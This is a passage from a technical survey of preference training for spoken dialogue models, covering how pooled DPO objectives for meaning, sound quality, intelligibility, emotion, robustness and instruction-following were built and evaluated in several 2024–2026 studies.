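The closest result for speech uses weighted losses without preference pairs. In *Preference-Aware Pareto Steering for Multi-Task Speech LLMs*, Jiang, Sunder and colleagues (2026) trained a model to transcribe speech, time-stamp words and translate. They found that loss weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 do not in general produce a trade-off in those proportions. Their method first trains a specialist for each task. During the main run, it compares the model's losses with those of the specialists and raises the weight of any task that lags behind its target. Averaged over six requested trade-offs, time-stamp error fell from 46.6 to 39.2 milliseconds and translation improved slightly,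 but the word error rate rose by 0.16 percentage points. These figures all come from single runs. If weights are this unreliable for three supervised tasks, a developer who sets 0.7 for instruction-following and 0.3 for empathy should measure the trained model's behaviour rather than assume it reflects those weights.

Speech tokens add problems that text experiments can't reveal. In MODPO, the empathy reward changes the target for the log-ratio gap over text and speech tokens combined. Training could therefore meet the new target by changing the voice, even if the reward model read only the transcript. If text tokens get stronger gradients than speech tokens, as in *WavAlign*, equal loss weights could also favour objectives about wording over objectives about sound.

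## Training one spoken model on several preference sets at once

In July 2026, Arora and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Sony published the most detailed experiment on pooled preferences for spoken dialogue. Their four preference sets cover a reply's meaning, sound quality, intelligibility and vocal emotion. The *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Fun Team, describes DPO training on robustness, instruction-following and empathy together, but in far less detail.

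### Align-SLM, the forerunner

In November 2024, Ji and colleagues found almost no research on preference training for spoken dialogue. The pioneering work they named, *Align-SLM* (Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2024), had a single objective, the meaning of the speech. It trained TWIST, a model with no text tokens. TWIST is given about three seconds of an audiobook and continues it in speech tokens.

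Lin and colleagues sampled several continuations of each clip, turned them into audio and transcribed them with the speech recogniser Whisper. A text model, Mistral 7B, then scored each transcript from 1 to 5. At first, a chosen continuation needed a score of at least 3 and little repetition, while a rejected one had a score of 1 or too much repetition. They measured repetition with auto-BLEU, the share of adjacent word pairs that occur more than once. After one round of training, they sampled again and raised the score thresholds to 4 for chosen continuations and 2 for rejected ones.

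They also tried labelling the pairs by perplexity, which is low when a text model can easily predict the words. Training on those labels cut the perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's speech from 114.9 to 52.1, but its accuracy at recognising the right ending of a spoken story fell from 69.7% to 67.7%. Training on labels from Mistral's scores raised that accuracy to 74.2%, while ordinary next-token training on the same data raised it to only 70.7%.

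Ten listeners also rated how meaningful each continuation of 100 clips was, and the average for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 3.48 to 3.73 out of 5. The real audiobook continuations, resynthesised from speech tokens, averaged 3.50, perhaps because they depended on parts of the book that the listeners had not heard. Predicted audio quality stayed about the same for the small model and rose for the large one. Mistral scored only the words, but these came from Whisper's transcript of the audio, so a garbled continuation was unlikely to score well.

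### Four preference sets from the same telephone calls

Arora and colleagues adopted this way of judging meaning and added three objectives for the voice. Their main model is turn-based. A single network, built on a text model with 1.7 billion parameters, transcribes the user's speech, writes a reply as text and then speaks it. The conversations come from Switchboard, a collection of about 300 hours of telephone calls between people.

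For each turn, the model wrote ten candidate replies and then spoke each of them ten times. Automatic tools scored the candidates, and the scores determined the pairs:

| Objective | Chosen | Rejected | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic quality | Text with a judge score above 6 and auto-BLEU below 30 | Text with a judge score below 5 or auto-BLEU above 30 | 51,100 | 31% |
| Audio quality | Recording with the highest UTMOS score | Recording with the lowest UTMOS score | 32,000 | 19% |
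| Intelligibility | Recording with the lowest word error rate, at most 25% | Recording with a word error rate at least 5 points higher | 61,000 | 37% |
| Emotion | Recording closest in emotion to the human speaker | Recording furthest from it, with a gap of more than 2% | 21,600 | 13% |

The semantic judge is the text model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scores a reply from 0 to 10 for coherence, relevance and fit with the conversation. Arora and colleagues set the thresholds after looking at the distribution of scores. A reply that scores between 5 and 6 without repeating itself goes into neither group, which removes many borderline replies.

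UTMOS predicts how natural listeners would rate a recording, on a scale from 1 to 5. The word error rate is the number of mistakes in a speech recogniser's transcript as a percentage of the words in the intended text. Here the intended text is the dialogue model's own reply, so a poor answer can have a perfect score if the model pronounces it clearly.

The emotion score compares a recording of the model's reply with what the person on the telephone actually said at that point. Emo2Vec turns the emotion in each recording into a list of numbers, and the score is the similarity between the two lists. This differs from measuring empathy, because if the person sounded bored, the most bored-sounding recording scores highest. The model's words may also call for a different emotion than the person's did. In one test dialogue, the user has already been somewhere for two weeks, and the person on the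 line answers, "Oh, my gosh!" The trained model replies that it is glad the user is doing well. A preference pair built from that turn would favour the recording in which the model's sentence sounded most astonished.

The four datasets together contain 165,700 pairs. Arora and colleagues mixed them and trained with the DPO loss without explicit weights, so each dataset's share in the table served as its weight. Those shares depend largely on how many candidates passed each filter. For example, a stricter margin for intelligibility would have given emotion a larger share.

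### Which tokens each preference set trains

For the three voice objectives, both recordings in a pair contain the same words. Suppose a developer instead compared the two replies about the train to the funeral, and the short one happened to have the higher UTMOS score. DPO would then make the condolences less likely, although the label was only about sound. With the text $s$ fixed, only the log-ratio gap for the speech remains:

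$$\Delta_{\text{voice}} = \log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x,s)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,s)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid x,s)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,s)}$$

The semantic pairs have the opposite problem. The judge read two texts, $s_w$ and $s_l$, and never heard them. If the loss covered the speech tokens as well, it would reinforce whatever recording came with the better text, even a badly pronounced one. The semantic gap therefore covers the text tokens only:

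$$\Delta_{\text{sem}} = \log\frac{P_\theta(s_w\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(s_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(s_l\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(s_l\mid x)}$$

Each gap $\Delta$ goes into the usual loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. Arora and colleagues also tried applying semantic DPO to text and speech together, and adding an SFT loss on the speech, but the text-only loss gave the strongest and most stable gains.

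These choices keep the labels separate, but one network still produces both kinds of token. So only tests of the trained models can show how much training on one kind affects the other.

### Separate and joint training

Arora and colleagues trained one model on each of the four preference sets, one on all four combined, and one on all but the emotion pairs. They tested the models on Eval2000, a separate set of conversations, with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as judge.

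| Measure | Before DPO | One objective | Joint, without emotion | Joint, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score (higher is better) | 6.18 | 6.33 | 6.29 | 6.33 |
| Replies scoring below 5 | 10.2% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| UTMOS (higher is better) | 2.16 | 3.06 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Word error rate (lower is better) | 6.1% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Emotion rank (lower is better) | 2.29 | 1.98 | not reported | 3.00 |

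The "one objective" column combines results from four different models. The first two figures come from the semantic model, the UTMOS score from the audio-quality model, the word error rate from the intelligibility model and the emotion rank from the emotion model. Arora and colleagues don't report how each model did on the other objectives. The audio-quality model, for example, might have become less intelligible, or more intelligible despite training on no intelligibility pairs. The table can therefore show whether joint training does as well on each objective as training on that objective alone, but it can't show how much each preference set helped or harmed the other objectives.

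The full joint model did as well as the semantic specialist on meaning. Both gained 0.15 points, which is small but statistically significant. Counting ties as half a win, the specialist beat the original model on 55.4% of replies, and the full joint model beat it on 54.4%. Much of the improvement came from having fewer bad replies. For example, when asked whether it had class on Friday, the original model said no and then talked about lunch and hair. The model with preference training gave a better, though still odd, answer, saying that it had class on Saturday instead and was therefore going to the wedding.

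Joint training kept about three quarters of the gain in UTMOS. All these models speak in voices copied from Switchboard's telephone recordings, which limits their sound quality. Moshi, which uses high-quality voice prompts, had a UTMOS score of 3.34 without this training, although the judge gave the content of its replies only 5.71.

Surprisingly, both joint models had a lower word error rate than the intelligibility specialist. One likely reason is that preferences for audio quality and intelligibility mostly agree, so training on each set of pairs also helps with the other objective. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports a similar pattern after applying DPO to a text-to-speech model. UTMOS, a measure of naturalness, rose on all ten test sets, and the word error rate fell on nine of them, including from 4.08% to 0.83% in German. In Hindi, the error rate rose from 3.39% to 4.99%.

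The joint models may also have gained from longer training. Arora and colleagues list two passes through the data for their DPO runs. With two passes and the same batch size, the joint model without emotion, which has 144,100 pairs, would have had 2.4 times as many updates as the intelligibility specialist. A fair comparison would give both models the same number of updates.

The error rates, including the 1.0%, also look lower than a user would experience from a single attempt. At test time, the model speaks each reply ten times, Whisper transcribes all ten, and the system keeps the recording with the fewest errors. The model before DPO was tested the same way, so the comparison is still fair.

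Each result comes from a single training run. The significance test on the judge scores allows for chance differences between test replies but not between training runs, and a different random seed could change the scores slightly. The gap between 6.29 and 6.33 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and the gap between 1.0% and 1.7% may be too.

### Why joint training made the emotion worse

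Emotion is the only objective on which the full joint model did worse than the model it started from, but the measure is relative. For every test reply, Arora and colleagues ranked five systems from 1 to 5 by how closely the emotion in the voice matched the human speaker's, then averaged the ranks. The five averages add up to 15, so one system's average can improve only if another's gets worse, and the ranks don't show how far apart the systems are.

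Moshi came last almost every time, with an average rank of 4.92. If the other four models had been equally good, each would have averaged about 2.5. The emotion specialist averaged 1.98, the model before DPO 2.29, an older model that replies without writing text first 2.81, and the joint model 3.00. The joint model therefore tended to match human emotion less well than the model without any preference training. Because ranks record only order, the loss in actual similarity could be large or very small.

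Arora and colleagues think the semantic judge is the cause, because it rewards safe, generic replies that leave little room for expression. In their example, a user begins to talk about a problem with going into teaching. The person on the telephone asked what grade the user had taught, while the trained model replied, "Yeah, I think that's true."

If they are right, the semantic specialist and the joint model without emotion pairs should also have poor emotion ranks. The emotion results include neither model, so this explanation remains untested. It fits their other example of a generic reply, "Yeah, I know, I know", less well. That reply has four adjacent word pairs, two of them identical. Its auto-BLEU, counted as in *Align-SLM*, is 50, well over the limit of 30, so the selection rule would have put it among the rejected replies and the semantic pairs should have discouraged it.

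The small share of emotion pairs in the pool, only 13%, may also explain part of the result, but not all of it. With two passes through the data, the joint model saw each emotion pair as often as the emotion specialist did. If the remaining pairs had been neutral about emotion, the joint model should have improved at least a little. Unless the result is chance, something in the other 87% must have counteracted the emotion pairs.

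The pairs about sound, which cover audio quality and intelligibility, may have been the cause. They make up 56% of the pool, and their labels affect the same speech tokens as the emotion labels, with the words held fixed. People on the telephone laugh, mumble and trail off. A recording that imitates this may match the human's emotion but still score worse on UTMOS or word error rate than one in a clear, even voice. The pool has 4.3 sound pairs for every emotion pair, so if the two kinds of label always disagreed about the same recordings, training would favour the even voice, by the vote-share argument for pooled data.

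*Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) gives this idea some support. It describes a speech synthesiser trained by online reinforcement learning with several rewards, including prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and UTMOS. Without the prosody reward, the emotion score was 62.9 instead of 92.3. Models from the preceding stage of training had scored between 81 and 90, which suggests that the remaining rewards reduced expressiveness. A synthesiser doesn't choose its words, so generic replies can't explain the drop. However, this was a different kind of model, trained by a different method.

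The results of Arora and colleagues point the same way, but more weakly. Adding the emotion pairs to the mixture raised the word error rate from 1.0% to 1.7%, while the judge score didn't fall. If training on emotion interfered mainly with meaning, one would expect the judge score to fall. With one run per model, this is only suggestive.

A developer could investigate much of this without training anything, by scoring all ten recordings of each text for UTMOS, word error rate and emotion. The conflict rate is how often the recording with the best UTMOS score is also among the worst for emotion. If it is low, the sound pairs probably didn't cause the loss of emotion. A training run with the emotion pairs repeated until they make up a third of the pool would then show whether a larger share is enough to restore the emotion. Arora and colleagues list simply pooling the datasets as a limitation,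 because it doesn't model the trade-offs between objectives.

### Whole-reply preferences in a full-duplex model

Arora and colleagues also applied preference training to SCoT-Response, a full-duplex model that works in blocks of two seconds. For each block, it transcribes what it has just heard, writes the next piece of its reply and speaks it. A judge can't sensibly score two seconds of a reply, since the fragment may stop in the middle of a sentence. The labels therefore apply to the complete reply, and the loss uses the sum over its blocks:

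$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{b} \log \pi_\theta\big(y_b \mid x,\; u_{<b},\; y_{<b}\big)$$

Here $y_b$ is block $b$ of the reply, $x$ is the conversation before the reply, and $u_{<b}$ and $y_{<b}$ are the user's audio and the model's output in the earlier blocks.

Suppose a chosen reply lasts six seconds and its three blocks have log-ratios of +1.5, −0.5 and +1, for a total of +2. If the rejected reply's three blocks have log-ratios of −1 each, its total is −3 and the gap is 5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is 0.47, the same as for a turn-based model with these totals. The second block of the chosen reply is less likely than under the reference model, but the loss depends only on the totals.

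The method is simple and needs no labels for fragments, but it gives the model no information about which block decided the preference. If a rejected reply starts well and goes wrong in its last two seconds, the gradient still lowers the log-probability of every block with the same weight. Good openings should also appear in chosen replies, which would raise their log-probability again, but this takes many preference pairs.

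The gains for the full-duplex model were modest. The judge score rose from 5.95 to 6.00, a third of the turn-based model's gain. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the words of the human reply, rose from 19.8 to 23.1, and perplexity fell from 42.3 to 25.0. The text became much more predictable, but the judge hardly rated it higher. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that perplexity can fall a long way without any gain in meaning. Arora and colleagues report only measures of the words for this model, so it is unclear whether the voice improved. None of the four preference sets concerns when the model speaks.

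### Robustness, instruction-following and empathy in one DPO stage

The experiment on Switchboard covers neither robustness nor instruction-following, and its emotion objective is only loosely related to empathy. Fun-Audio-Chat comes closer to covering the full list of goals. It generates text and speech tokens in parallel. The Tongyi Fun Team built one version with 8 billion parameters and another with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active at a time.

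SFT came before DPO and had two phases. The team first trained at a high learning rate and then averaged the result half-and-half with the original text model to recover lost knowledge. After that, they continued at a low learning rate. The DPO stage followed, with four kinds of preference:

- **Robustness:** replies that stay good when the speech is noisy or varied, based on recordings of real speech.
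- **Instruction-following:** replies that do what the user asked, including requests about emotion, style and prosody.
- **Audio understanding:** replies that show an accurate grasp of what is in the audio.
- **Empathy:** replies that recognise the user's emotion and respond to it suitably.

The team computed the DPO loss across all four, aiming to learn one preference signal that balances them. They don't report any weights, the number of pairs, or who or what chose the preferred response in each pair. They also don't compare the model before and after DPO, or joint training with separate training. The model's scores therefore reflect the whole training process, including millions of hours of speech data.

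Those scores were strong for late 2025. On VoiceBench, a collection of spoken tests, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 83.2, while the best of six open models of similar size averaged 76.9. On the part that tests how well models follow precise instructions, it scored 78.5, against 66.5 for the next best. Its lead was smaller (66.3 against 63.1) on SD-QA, which has questions in different accents and is the closest of these tests to a measure of robustness.

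VStyle, a benchmark for spoken style, can be used to compare instruction-following and empathy. A model that accepts audio input scores the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives a simple average of the three scores for following instructions about the voice, and another of the four empathy scores (for anger, sadness, anxiety and joy).

| Model | Instructions, English | Instructions, Mandarin | Empathy, English | Empathy, Mandarin |
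|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio (7B) | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat (8B) | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat (30B) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-Audio | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Fun-Audio-Chat is clearly better than Kimi-Audio, an open model of about the same size, at following instructions about the voice, but slightly worse at empathy. The larger version of Fun-Audio-Chat does a little better than the smaller one on instructions and worse on empathy. The instruction pairs may have outweighed the empathy pairs, or the difference may already have been there after SFT. Testing the model from just before the DPO stage would help decide between these explanations.

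The results were more favourable on the team's own test set, where the 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-Audio on empathy that depends on the user's tone of voice (3.85 to 3.20) and very slightly on empathy that depends on the words (4.80 to 4.73). It lost on instruction-following (3.98 to 4.53). On VStyle, GPT-Audio was clearly ahead in English and about level in Mandarin, so the advantage in empathy depends on the test. The team acknowledges that the model's empathy varies between situations and that its voice sometimes fails to convey the emotion or style a user asked for.

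They also built a full-duplex version, which handled turns correctly in 99.94% of tests at the smaller model size and 100% at the larger. Preference training did not contribute to these results, because the full-duplex version was built from the model as it was before the DPO stage.

JD.com's more recent *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) includes empathy and instruction-following among its goals but uses DPO for only some of them. The SFT model writes several text replies to each prompt. One judge scores knowledge and reasoning, another scores compliance with instructions, and fixed rules check requirements such as a word limit. The developers teach empathy without DPO, by having the model infer the speaker's age, gender and emotional state from the audio and consider them when it plans a reply.

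*JoyAI-Talker* also describes building spoken and written preference pairs separately and combining them only for the DPO run. When the prompt is spoken, both replies in a pair come from the model's answers to the spoken version, even if its answers to the same prompt in writing are better. JD.com's researchers argue that a mixed pair would mostly reflect the general gap between the two kinds of input, and that this gap would be too large to learn from.

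## Building preference pairs for robustness and instruction-following

The Tongyi Fun Team trained Fun-Audio-Chat on preferences about robustness and instruction-following but did not describe how it built the pairs. Most of the available detail comes from related work on speech recognition, speech synthesis, and text models whose answers a synthesiser reads aloud. The methods for building pairs in this work apply fairly directly to spoken dialogue, but the results may not, since most of these systems produce only text.

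### From spoken prompts to pairs

Developers usually build pairs in five steps:

1. Collect spoken prompts, either by recording people or by synthesising written requests.
2. Sample several replies to each prompt.
3. Score every reply, using human listeners, a judge model or a fixed rule.
4. Pair a high-scoring reply with a low-scoring one, and drop pairs whose scores are too close.
5. Remove pairs that differ for the wrong reason.

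Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, give an unusually exact rule for the score gap. Their model produced several replies to each prompt, and a judge model scored them from 0 to 100 for how well they suited speech. If the best reply scored below 90, they discarded the prompt. Otherwise the best reply became the chosen one, and another reply could be the rejected one only if 1.5 times its score was below the chosen reply's. With scores of 96, 82, 63 and 40, only the replies that scored 63 and 40 could be the rejected one.

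Requiring a wide gap between the two replies' scores protects against errors by the judge, because DPO gives a near-tie as much weight as a clear win. However, the rule also discards every prompt for which the model can't yet produce a good reply, and those may be the prompts where it most needs training.

The fifth step matters because the model learns from every difference between the two replies in a pair, including accidental ones. *EmpDPO* (2026) describes a speech synthesiser trained to stress particular words. Its developers kept a pair only if both recordings met minimum levels for clarity, sound quality and similarity to the intended voice. For clarity, a speech recogniser's transcript could have at most 20% of its characters wrong. This left only 5,171 pairs in six languages. If only the chosen recording had needed to pass, many pairs would have contrasted clear speech with garbled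 speech, and the model would have learned little about stress from them.

The choice of score can matter even more. *Breaking the Quality–Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction* (2026), which is about isolating one person's voice from a mixture, sampled 16 outputs for each mixture and paired the best with the worst. Depending on the ranking metric, DPO either improved the model or led it to exploit the metric and collapse.

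Developers also have to decide whose replies to use. A rejected reply is most useful if it is a mistake the model makes, which favours sampling from the model itself. But replies from other sources can work too. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, built pairs from the replies of Falcon, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, plus some written by people. Training on these pairs improved OLMo, a text model that had produced none of the replies. *Voxtral* (2025) trains a model that takes in speech and answers in text, sampling two replies from the current model for each prompt during training. This online form of DPO improved the replies more than ordinary DPO did.

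### Making a robustness pair

Suppose a user beside a busy road asks, "How far is fifty miles in kilometres? One sentence, please." A lorry passes, and the model hears "fifteen". To build a pair from this request, a developer needs a clean recording $a$ and a degraded copy $\tilde{a}$ with traffic noise mixed in. The model answers both:

$$x = \tilde{a}, \qquad y_w \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid a), \qquad y_l \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid \tilde{a})$$

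The chosen reply $y_w$ is "Fifty miles is about eighty kilometres", and the rejected reply $y_l$ is "Fifteen miles is about twenty-four kilometres". The input $x$ is the noisy recording for both replies, so DPO raises the probability of the right answer when the noise is present. If the model answers correctly despite the noise, there is no pair, and the developer can make the noise louder or move on to another example.

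The same method works for other kinds of degradation. For hesitation, a language model can add an "um" or a false start to the written request before a synthesiser reads it. For accents, the developer can use an accented synthetic voice or, better, recordings of people with that accent asking the same question.

However, the noise may have drowned out the word completely. Training on such a pair teaches the model to guess, and in another recording the user may have said "fifteen". If human listeners can't make out the number either, it is better to use a question as the chosen reply: "Did you say fifteen or fifty?"

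Replies to clean audio may also differ from replies to noisy audio in ways unrelated to the mishearing, such as length or confidence. JD.com's researchers had a similar worry about mixing replies to spoken and written prompts. The developer can avoid the problem by sampling several replies to the noisy recording and choosing one that responds to what the speaker actually said, if any do.

The judge needs an accurate record of what the user said. For *Voxtral*, a text reward model ranked the replies using a transcript instead of the audio. Such a judge can detect a mishearing if the transcript is correct. But if the transcript comes from a speech recogniser that made the same mistake, the judge will reward it, so it is safer to use the text the recording was made from.

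### How VoiceBench measures robustness

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) is a set of spoken tests that many developers now use. It covers general knowledge, instruction-following and safety, with between 200 and about 3,100 prompts in each part. Two parts use human recordings: CommonEval, which people recorded on their own devices, and SD-QA, which has questions in 11 regional accents. Most of the rest is synthesised speech.

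To measure robustness, Chen and colleagues used 199 open-ended questions and changed one thing at a time. They varied the speaker's speed, age, pitch, volume and accent. They also simulated poor conditions by removing high frequencies (as distance does), cutting off loud peaks, adding echo, dropping pieces of the signal, and mixing in white noise or background chatter. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the drop from the score on clean speech was the measure of robustness.

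They also had GPT-4o rewrite the questions to include the kinds of mistakes people make when talking. The table shows the average drop in score across six systems.

| Change to the request | Average fall in score |
|---|---|
| Mispronounced word | 20.3% |
| Self-correction | 12.6% |
| Interjection, such as "well" | 10.0% |
| Filled pause, such as "uh" | 10.0% |
| Repeated word | 9.3% |
| False start | 3.3% |
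| Grammatical error | 2.7% |

In their example of a self-correction, the speaker says "nocebo" and corrects it to "placebo", but the assistant may still explain "nocebo". The six systems date from 2024, so the sizes of these falls are out of date, but their order is still a sensible guide to which pairs to build first. Language models are trained on text that contains plenty of bad grammar but few misheard words.

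Most voice changes had little effect until they passed a threshold. End-to-end models, for example, handled moderate speed changes but got much worse below 0.5 or above 1.5 times normal speed. Mildly degraded audio will therefore produce few replies based on mishearing, and so few preference pairs.

The fall in score is a percentage of the clean score, so a weak model can look robust because its clean score is already low. With false starts, one of the weakest models fell by only 2.3%, from 2.25 to 2.20. Developers should report both scores. VoiceBench also scores only the text of a reply, as *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025) points out, so a model could answer a noisy question in a garbled voice without losing points. Another benchmark, VocalBench, tests both robustness to noise and the sound of the reply.

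When Chen and colleagues replaced the real recordings in CommonEval with synthetic ones, every system they compared scored higher. Most gained a little, but VITA went from 2.15 to 3.21. Synthetic accents also lowered scores less than real ones, perhaps because synthesisers drift towards standard English. Preference pairs built from synthetic accents could have the same weakness. The *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* describes using synthesised speech for SFT and varied real recordings for the robustness part of DPO, which is a sensible division if real recordings are scarce.

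### Learning from failed transcriptions

*From Oracle to Noisy Context* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO to correct mishearings, though its task is transcription rather than dialogue. The model transcribes a talk one utterance at a time, using the text of earlier utterances as context. In practice, that text is the model's own transcript, so one error can lead to another.

They first ran SFT with imperfect transcripts from the speech recogniser Whisper as context. In one version, they hid the context half the time so that the model would keep using the audio. The trained model then transcribed its own training data, and they selected the utterances where its word error rate was above 20%. Each of these hard negatives became a preference pair, with the true transcript as chosen and the model's attempt as rejected. They then compared DPO on these pairs with a second round of SFT on the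 same utterances.

The table gives word error rates on TED talks for the version that hid the context half the time. In the last two columns, unrelated text replaced the context.

| Earlier utterances as context | SFT | Second SFT | DPO | SFT, unrelated context | DPO, unrelated context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 7.3% | 5.3% | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 8.0% | 5.2% | 9.5% | 5.3% |
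| 4 | 7.8% | 9.2% | 5.7% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 5.5% |

DPO reduced errors at every context length, which the second round of SFT never did. Guo and colleagues argue that SFT only shows the model the right transcript, whereas DPO also makes the model's particular mistake less likely. The most extreme case was the version that always had context during SFT. With five earlier utterances, its error rate was 136%, which is possible because invented words count as errors. A second round of SFT reduced the rate to 73%, while DPO reduced it to 5.3%.

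These results depend on an adjustment after training. Guo and colleagues stored the changes from DPO in a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, and used it at a quarter of its training strength. With two utterances of context, this gave the 5.2% error rate in the table. The error rate was 8.4% at half strength and 53% at five-eighths, so DPO had evidently changed the model far too much. They describe this adjustment only for the DPO adapter, so the second round of SFT may not have had the same chance to benefit.

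DPO also helped at the other thresholds tested, so the 20% cut-off was not critical. For dialogue, the harder part is finding the chosen reply. Each recording has one correct transcript, which the dataset already contains, but a spoken question can have many good answers.

### Interruptions by a second speaker

Sometimes the model recognises every word correctly but attributes some of them to the wrong person. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks which company developed the game Uncharted. A bystander says to check first whether it is a Sony exclusive. Qwen2.5-Omni combined the two utterances and named the developer of a game that doesn't exist.

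Lee and colleagues built TPI-Train, a dataset of 88,000 examples of bystanders interrupting a user, to train models to tell speakers apart. They used it for supervised fine-tuning, not DPO. About 80,000 examples have two synthetic voices. In half of these, the bystander says something useful, such as "Get the decaf one" when the user adds coffee to a shopping list, and the target reply asks the user to confirm. In the other half, the target reply ignores the bystander.

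The remaining 8,000 examples, called hard negatives, are recordings rather than rejected replies. Each repeats the words of an interruption in a single voice, as if the user had changed their mind. The table shows what this small part of the data contributed to fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni.

| Training data | Handled a real interruption correctly | Mistook one speaker for two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 12% |
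| Interruptions | 82% | 86% |
| Interruptions and ordinary requests | 82% | 67% |
| Both, plus the one-voice recordings | 83% | 16% |

Without the one-voice recordings, the model learned to spot interruptions from the words alone. Ordinary single-speaker requests helped only a little because their words don't resemble an interruption. On 100 recordings of real people, the fully trained model handled 60% of interruptions correctly, up from 17% before training. It handled 83% correctly on synthetic speech, and this gap is another reason to include real voices.

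Matched recordings like these would also suit DPO, though Lee and colleagues didn't try it. Take one recording with two voices and one with a single voice, both with the same words. For the two-voice recording, the chosen reply treats the second remark as an interruption and the rejected reply treats everything as coming from the user. For the one-voice recording, the labels are the other way round. If the model ignores the voices, the log-ratio gap between these two replies is the same for both recordings. With $u$ for that gap times $\beta$, the average loss is

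$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(u) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-u)$$

This is lowest at $u = 0$, where it is 0.69, its value at the start of training. The model can only reduce the loss by using information about who is speaking.

### Pairs about the content of an answer

When a user asks for one sentence, three examples or no jargon, a short program or a judge model can easily sort the sampled replies into those that comply and those that don't. VoiceBench includes 345 requests with checkable instructions like these, adapted from the written benchmark IFEval. Chen and colleagues kept only requests of fewer than 50 words and removed instructions that are hard to convey in speech.

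For the question about fifty miles, a second sampled reply might be, "Fifty miles is about eighty kilometres. To convert it yourself, multiply by eight and divide by five." This is correct, but the user asked for one sentence, so the instruction-following pair has the short answer as the chosen reply and this one as the rejected reply. Because both replies correctly answer the spoken question, the preference depends only on the one-sentence limit.

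However, the two replies in this pair also differ in length. If most instructions in the dataset set an upper limit, the chosen reply will usually be the shorter one, and the model may just learn to say less. To counter this, the developer can add requests such as "explain it step by step", where the longer reply is the chosen one, a remedy similar to the one-voice recordings in TPI-Train. The developer can also compare the average lengths of chosen and rejected replies before training.

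These labels concern only the words, so the loss can leave out the speech tokens. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) did this after DPO on all tokens had caused mismatches between text and audio. Training a model to follow instructions about the voice requires pairs of recordings.

### Answers that suit listening

Users have to be able to follow a spoken reply by ear, even though they seldom ask for this. Cho and colleagues checked how much this matters by having people rate GPT-4's answers to 80 questions, both in writing and as audio. Ratings for relevance, helpfulness and correctness hardly differed. However, the rating for length, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.70 in writing to 1.44 in speech, and in 90% of the cases with a lowered rating, the answer was too long.

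They then collected 20,000 preference pairs from people who only listened. To get varied replies, they combined three models, four prompts and three levels of randomness, and added the human-written answer to each question. This gave 37 sources of replies and 666 possible pairings. The 71 annotators had to hear both replies in full, in random order, before choosing one. Before starting, each had to agree well enough with the researchers on a trial batch of ten.

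Cho and colleagues used the pairs to train the text models OLMo and Falcon, each with 7 billion parameters. They also tried prompting the models with advice from radio journalism and a few example answers. Each approach alone beat the original models in listening tests, and combining them worked best. Listeners preferred the combination to the original or called a tie 76.2% of the time. Each comparison used only 60 questions.

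OLMo's average reply shrank from 211 words to 96 with the combined method, but Falcon's grew from 45 to 51, so the models didn't just learn to be brief. Falcon was terse before training and sometimes remained so. When asked which nation had once ruled Goa, the trained model answered only "Portugal", and the listener preferred a longer reply from GPT-4 that gave some background. In other cases, Falcon asked a follow-up question without first fulfilling the request. A single label for "the better reply to hear" covers both style and substance, so it can't show which of the two is getting worse.

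### Keeping general ability

Zhao and colleagues measured style and general ability separately. Their Japanese model takes in speech and writes text for a synthesiser. They translated the pairs from Cho and colleagues, added pairs from their own scoring rule, and trained with a weighted loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The SFT part raises the probability of the chosen reply directly, which DPO alone doesn't guarantee.

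They tried values of $w$ from 0.5 to 0.99, and higher values generally gave replies that suited speech better. DPO dominates less than these values suggest, because their formula sums the SFT loss over tokens. A 100-token reply with an average loss of 1 per token has an SFT loss of 100, which still contributes 1 when weighted by 0.01 at $w = 0.99$. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the SFT loss can still have a real influence.

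A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on two small benchmarks, one with 34 spoken-style tasks and the other with 36 written-style tasks.

| Model | Spoken-style tasks | Written-style tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.91 | 3.97 |
| With a prompt asking for spoken style | 2.94 | not reported |
| After DPO and SFT | 2.97 | 3.78 |
| After DPO and SFT, with the prompt | 3.44 | not reported |

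Training and prompting each achieved little alone but a good deal together. Training alone left replies at about 300 words. The prompt alone cut them to 66, which may have been too short, and the combination averaged 78. Training without the prompt lowered the score on the written-style tasks by 5%. The effect on general ability is unknown for the trained model with the prompt, which scored 3.44. With so few tasks, a couple of replies can also shift an average noticeably.

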